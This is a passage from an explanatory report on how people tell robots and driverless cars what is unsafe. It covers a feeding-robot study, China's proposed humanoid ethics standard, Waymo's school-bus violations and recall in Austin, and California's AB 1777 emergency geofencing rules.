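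Four of the five participants agreed after eating that they had felt confident of staying safe, and so did Ko, although he had just had to use the emergency button. Perhaps it reassured him that the button worked. His views deserve weight because he knows the robot and the need for it well, but he also helped to design it. Nanavati and colleagues want to repeat the home study with other users to address possible bias.

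A small sample is much better at revealing problems than at measuring how often they occur. A single failed press is enough to show that the stop system needs work, and it can be fixed before anyone knows the exact failure rate. The participants also revealed how stopping depends on chewing, which a test with people who can use their hands might well miss. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026) tested feeding and meal preparation with five people per task, aged 20 to 26, who rated perceived safety. For meal preparation with sharp tools, the researchers sensibly left out the version of the robot without constraints, so the study can't show how much the constraints helped there.

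### China's proposal on intimate contact

On 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced that it would seek comments on a plan to draft a mandatory national standard for the ethical design of humanoid robots. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, gives the comment period as 3 to 9 December. The ministry was asking whether to start the project, and no finished or binding standard existed. ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) reports that drafting would take 18 months and involve manufacturers such as UBTech and Unitree.

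Under the plan, users would have to explicitly confirm intimate physical interaction in advance, according to Global Times (2026). Robots would also have to keep reminding people that they are robots, and users could switch off a robot's "emotional mode" with one touch.

The reports do not define intimate contact or specify how long a confirmation would last. The feeding arm is not a humanoid, so the standard would presumably not cover it, but a humanoid that fed people would raise the same questions. If users had to confirm every approach to the mouth, the robot's default settings would comply but its automatic approach would not. This requirement would protect people from an arm that moves in unexpectedly, but it would demand extra effort from those who find each input hardest. A single confirmation for the whole meal would be easy to give but would offer little protection if the person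 started to cough partway through.

A user who has agreed to contact also needs a way to end it. The reported plan includes a one-touch control for the emotional mode but mentions none for stopping contact. That requirement may belong in the separate mechanical safety standard, one of eight others on which the ministry sought comments at the same time. For users who cannot push the robot away, the drafters would need to require a stop control that works without a phone and that a person can use with a full mouth.

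## Driverless taxis, school buses and emergency scenes

A bus driver who sees a driverless taxi go past children in the road has no app or stop button, unlike someone who eats with a robot arm. The driver's concern has to reach the company that runs the taxi, and the company has to act on it.

Two American cases give some idea of how well people can tell driverless taxis what is unsafe. In Austin, Texas, the school district reported for months that taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, were illegally passing its buses. A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets emergency officials tell a whole fleet to leave an area.

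### Why the taxis drove on

Drivers in every US state must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm (a folding stop sign on the side of the bus) out. In Texas they must also remain stopped, so this is an "until" rule, like the one about the kitchen and the stove.

In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained the fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety. The taxis were already designed to get out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted what other road users would do. After that, a taxi that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on to clear the way. Both rules are sensible, but the software wrongly put clearing the way ahead of staying stopped.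 Waymo installed a correction in November that reversed the order.

### From a bus camera to a software update

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo taxi in Atlanta stopped beside a school bus, then drove round the front of it near children who were getting off. A local television station broadcast video of the incident. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the federal investigation into the violations on 17 October, cites media reports as the reason and lists no reports from the manufacturer.

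FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that bus drivers in Austin had not reported any taxis. The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) checked its camera footage only after the Atlanta case. School Transportation News reports that all 519 of the district's buses have cameras. Software picks out likely violations, staff at the contractor BusPatrol filter them, and the school police decide whether to send the vehicle's owner a ticket.

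By October the cameras had recorded 12 violations by Waymo. On 29 October the district's lawyer asked the company to pay $2,100 in fines and fix the problem immediately, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. The next day, a Waymo safety committee decided to send out the correction without waiting for the next scheduled release. The lawyer's letter may have hurried that decision, but it probably didn't prompt the correction itself. Waymo's own monitoring had found an early case on 22 September, and its engineers had already identified the cause and written the correction. NHTSA had also been investigating for two weeks.

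On 5 November Waymo wrote to the Austin school district that software updates were in place. The district replied on 20 November in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code* (2025). It had by then recorded 19 violations, five of them after Waymo's letter. In one, a taxi passed a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended" and demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its taxis would obey the law.

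That conclusion may have been premature, because Waymo installed the correction gradually between 5 and 17 November, and the cameras had recorded all 19 violations by 14 November. The five taxis may not have received the correction yet. If so, the mistake was telling the district that it was in place.

In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA's defects office, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at those hours, fixed the fault or planned a recall. Waymo agreed to a recall but would not suspend service (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The recall of 3,067 vehicles, filed on 10 December, put the problem on the public record but did not change the taxis, because all of them already had the software update.

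Every taxi had the correction by 1 December, so a violation that day was stronger evidence that the problem remained. That month the district supplied seven buses for about four hours so that two Waymo cars could record the buses' lights and stop arms. School Transportation News reports two or three violations after that session.

### Before and after the update

FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* gives dates for the later violations up to 12 January. Federal investigators list another on 14 January, and Talk1370 reports one on 25 March. Together with the district's letter, these give the following record for Austin:

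| Period | State of the software | Weeks | Violations | Per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 Aug – 4 Nov 2025 | No correction | 11.1 | 14 | 1.3 |
| 5 – 17 Nov | Correction on some taxis | 1.9 | 5 | 2.7 |
| 18 Nov – 31 Dec | Correction on all taxis | 6.3 | 4 | 0.6 |
| 1 Jan – 9 Mar 2026 | Same, after the data session | 9.7 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 10 Mar – 9 Nov | Further changes, according to Waymo | 35.0 | 1 known | – |

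The total up to 9 March is 25, which matches the number of tickets that the district's police reported to The Texas Tribune (2026).

There were six violations in the 16 weeks between 18 November and 9 March. If school holidays took up three of those weeks, the rate was 6/13, or about 0.46 a week, which is about 63% lower than the 1.26 a week before the update. If the true rate had not changed, chance would produce a fall at least this large about 3% of the time. So the update probably reduced violations, but it did not stop them.

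A rate per mile or per encounter with a bus would be more useful than these weekly rates. Calculating the rate per mile would require Waymo's mileage in Austin, and NHTSA's October 2025 figure of about two million miles a week is national. Waymo was expanding in Austin and served 140 square miles of the city by January. If its taxis were encountering more buses by then, their behaviour improved by more than 63%.

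The counts also depend on what the cameras record and what the police accept as a violation. Education Week (2026) gives a total of 23 incidents by late January, but FOX 7 Austin had already counted 24 by then. One of FOX 7 Austin's dates, 13 December, may be wrong because it was a Saturday.

The recall also doesn't seem to cover every cause. Waymo linked 12 tickets to the fault, so at least seven of the district's first 19 violations were not among them. Education Week reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025, three months before the faulty release.

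### Most incidents came after the fix

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether an earlier recall had worked. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix.

This seems to contradict the Austin record, where 19 of the 26 known violations came before that date. NHTSA presumably counted incidents in other cities, or ones that never led to a ticket. The numbers can't be compared because NHTSA's filing marks the totals as confidential, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post about the filing.

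Most of the errors can also come after the fix even if it greatly reduced the error rate, because the period after it is so much longer. The installation ended about eight weeks after the first known case of the fault, and the query opened almost a year later. If the taxis made 12 of these errors in the first eight weeks and then made them at a quarter of that rate, they would still make about 19 over the next 50 weeks. NHTSA's statement therefore shows that the problem continued after the fix, which is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the fix failed.

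Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. If true, this is better evidence of progress than anything in the table. There were roughly 20 school weeks between the start of April and 9 November, so at 0.46 violations a week we would expect about nine. Zero would be very unlikely unless something had changed. But the claim is the company's own, and part of the change may be that taxis now meet fewer stopped buses. Aldis (2026) reports in *Austin leaders urge drivers to be cautious as school starts* that the district moved its high-school stops to central hubs for the new school year.

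### The taxi that asked

One of the January violations had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety changes, describes it in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo taxi came upon a school bus picking up students on a four-lane road. The taxi was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, an employee who advises the taxis in uncertain situations. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the taxi drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

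The taxi asked a person, as the research on clarifying questions recommends, but the person gave the wrong answer. KnowNo's guarantee holds only if people answer correctly, and updating the taxi's priorities can't prevent wrong answers either. Waymo could train its assistants better, or require a second person to agree before a taxi passes anything that might be a school bus. The taxi could also wait, since nobody was on board and another minute's delay would have done little harm.

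### Compared with human drivers

Waymo's chief safety officer said the November updates had made its performance around school buses "better than human drivers", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). The events of 12 January give this some support, because five ordinary passenger vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the taxi did.

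The district's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, and Waymo's 26 are about one in 270 of those. Waymo's taxis did better than the average driver only if they made up more than one in 270 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. Waymo considered the rates for human drivers before it decided on the recall, but the recall report doesn't include them, so outsiders can't check the comparison.

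Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". This comparison is partly unfair, because all of Waymo's tickets go to one owner with many vehicles. If 25 different people had each received one ticket, nobody would call them repeat offenders. But the taxis share the same software, so one correction ought to reach all of them, and it seems reasonable to expect a fleet to learn at least as fast as a person.

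Nobody was hurt in any of the Austin cases, but that is weak evidence that the passes were safe. With no collisions in 26 passes, we can be 95% confident only that the risk of a collision is below about 11% per pass. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* describes 22 recordings, and children were visible in seven of them. Waymo points out that its cars have far fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do, and NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) notes that independent analyses support the company's general claim to be safer. The taxis can be safer overall and still be bad at stopping for school buses, because encounters with school buses are a tiny part of their driving.

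### What fire crews and police complained about

San Francisco's fire department has repeatedly complained that driverless cars enter emergency zones, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*. Austin logged 230 problems with self-driving cars between 2023 and March 2026, including collisions, blocked traffic and cars that ignored directions from police officers.

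Some officials thought the situation was getting worse. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse* summarises a meeting between NHTSA and emergency officials from both cities. San Francisco's emergency director described "backsliding" on things that had improved. One caller waited 53 minutes on Waymo's emergency hotline. A power cut in December 2025 stranded more than a thousand Waymo cars in San Francisco, and emergency services had to help remove about 60 of them.

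In the best-known case, on 1 March 2026, a Waymo taxi blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. A police officer got in and drove the taxi into a parking garage within two minutes of arriving, and the ambulance took another street. Local emergency officials said the blockage did not significantly affect the response. Austin had trained its crews for such cases, and the taxi had controls that an officer could use, whereas a car without a steering wheel would have been much harder to move.

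### Thirty seconds and two minutes

California's law, AB 1777, dates from 2024, and its main requirements began on 1 July 2026. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted detailed rules in April 2026. An emergency official now has several ways to reach a driverless car or its operator:

- a telephone line reserved for emergencies;
- a two-way voice link in the car, so that somebody standing next to it can talk to a remote operator;
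- manual controls that let an official move the car;
- an emergency geofencing directive, which is an electronic message that closes an area to the company's fleet.

Companies that run driverless cars must answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). After a geofencing directive, they have two minutes to tell their cars to leave the area. Cars outside the area may not enter until the incident is over. The DMV can restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars break this rule.

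A geofencing directive sets a no-go area for driverless taxis, much as spoken instructions do for laboratory robots. It avoids some of the difficulties of spoken instructions. An official marks the area electronically, so no vision model has to work out what "the area round the fire" means. Only authorised officials can send a directive, so a stranger can't close a street by asking. The directive also ends with the incident, whereas one laboratory system kept an area off limits after the danger had gone.

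But the delay matters, as it did for the coffee robot. At 25 miles an hour a car covers about 1.3 km in two minutes, so a taxi more than a kilometre away could reach the fire before the company has to pass on the message. The official also needs time to notice that driverless cars are a problem and to draw the zone. A directive is therefore more useful for a fire that burns for hours than for the first minutes after a shooting. It also can't clear stalled cars, such as those stranded in the power cut, because they can't follow an instruction to leave.

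There seems to be no public record yet of an official using a directive, so we don't know how quickly fleets clear an area in practice or how often officials draw the zone in the wrong place.

AB 1777 lets police issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, and the company must report the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, according to Assemblymember Ting's office (2024). Critics cited by Land Line objected that the law did not specify what would happen next. Under the DMV's rules, the department may now restrict, suspend or revoke a company's permit if it can't fix the problem, Jacobs reports in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*. A later law adds penalties for blocking emergency crews for more than 30 minutes and requires local technicians, but it does not start until 1 July 2028, according to Moon (2026) in *California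 will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*.

### An officer's wave

Police officers usually direct traffic with their hands, and the Austin log includes cases where driverless cars did not follow their signals. Hand signals are hard for software to interpret because the same wave can mean "go" or "turn back", depending on where the officer is looking, and someone waving at a car may be hailing a taxi. The car also has to recognise who is entitled to give orders.

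California's main answer is to provide other ways to give the order. An early version of the bill, described in the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 1777 (Ting)* (2024), required a remote operator to be able to disable the car, let an official move it, or move it as the official directs. An officer whose signals don't work can then tell a person what to do. This should be more reliable than gestures, but it takes longer. An officer at a busy junction can turn back ten human drivers in 30 seconds, but can't stop to talk to a remote operator about each driverless car. The remote operator may also misunderstand, as the assistant in Michigan did.

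### A software fix or an immediate limit

In Austin, it took about eight weeks from the first known case of the fault for every taxi to get the correction, and violations continued after that. A geofencing directive is supposed to reach a fleet in two minutes, but directives could not have solved Austin's problem. The driving software itself has to handle a danger that keeps recurring in new places. Austin's 519 buses make many short stops, and a bus would usually have moved on by the time a company had told its fleet to avoid it.

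The district had asked for a different immediate limit, keeping the taxis off the road during school-run hours. Waymo could have done this within a day, without its engineers first having to understand the fault. The company's argument against it has some merit. If human drivers do worse around school buses, sending passengers back to them for eight hours a day could increase illegal passes. But Waymo was asking the district to accept this comparison while its taxis were breaking the law more than once a week, and it had not published the figures the district needed to check it. A pause from the district's first letter until every taxi had the correction would have stopped school-run service for less than three weeks.

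Texas has barred cities from regulating driverless cars since 2017, so the district could not force Waymo to act, and its strongest tool was a $300 ticket. Waymo paid all 25 tickets on time, for a total of $7,500. The tickets are a useful record of what happened, but they gave the company little financial reason to hurry.

On 17 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard" (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Waymo linked the stoppage to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. It then paused freeway driving in all five US areas where it had offered the service (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

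Waymo had known about construction zones for some time. Its safety committee began a series of meetings that led to a recall in April, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). As with the school buses, engineering work had started well before outsiders lost patience but had not solved the problem. The order was much cruder than a software fix because it also closed hundreds of miles of freeway with no construction on them. This is over-conservative, like closing off half a living room to protect a rug, but it may be acceptable for a few weeks if the alternative is a car driving at speed among road workers.

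Somebody must eventually judge whether the new software is good enough to end an order like this. The DMV would need to know how many construction zones the cars had driven through, in tests or with a safety driver, for each error. A count of errors alone would not be enough, as the school buses showed.
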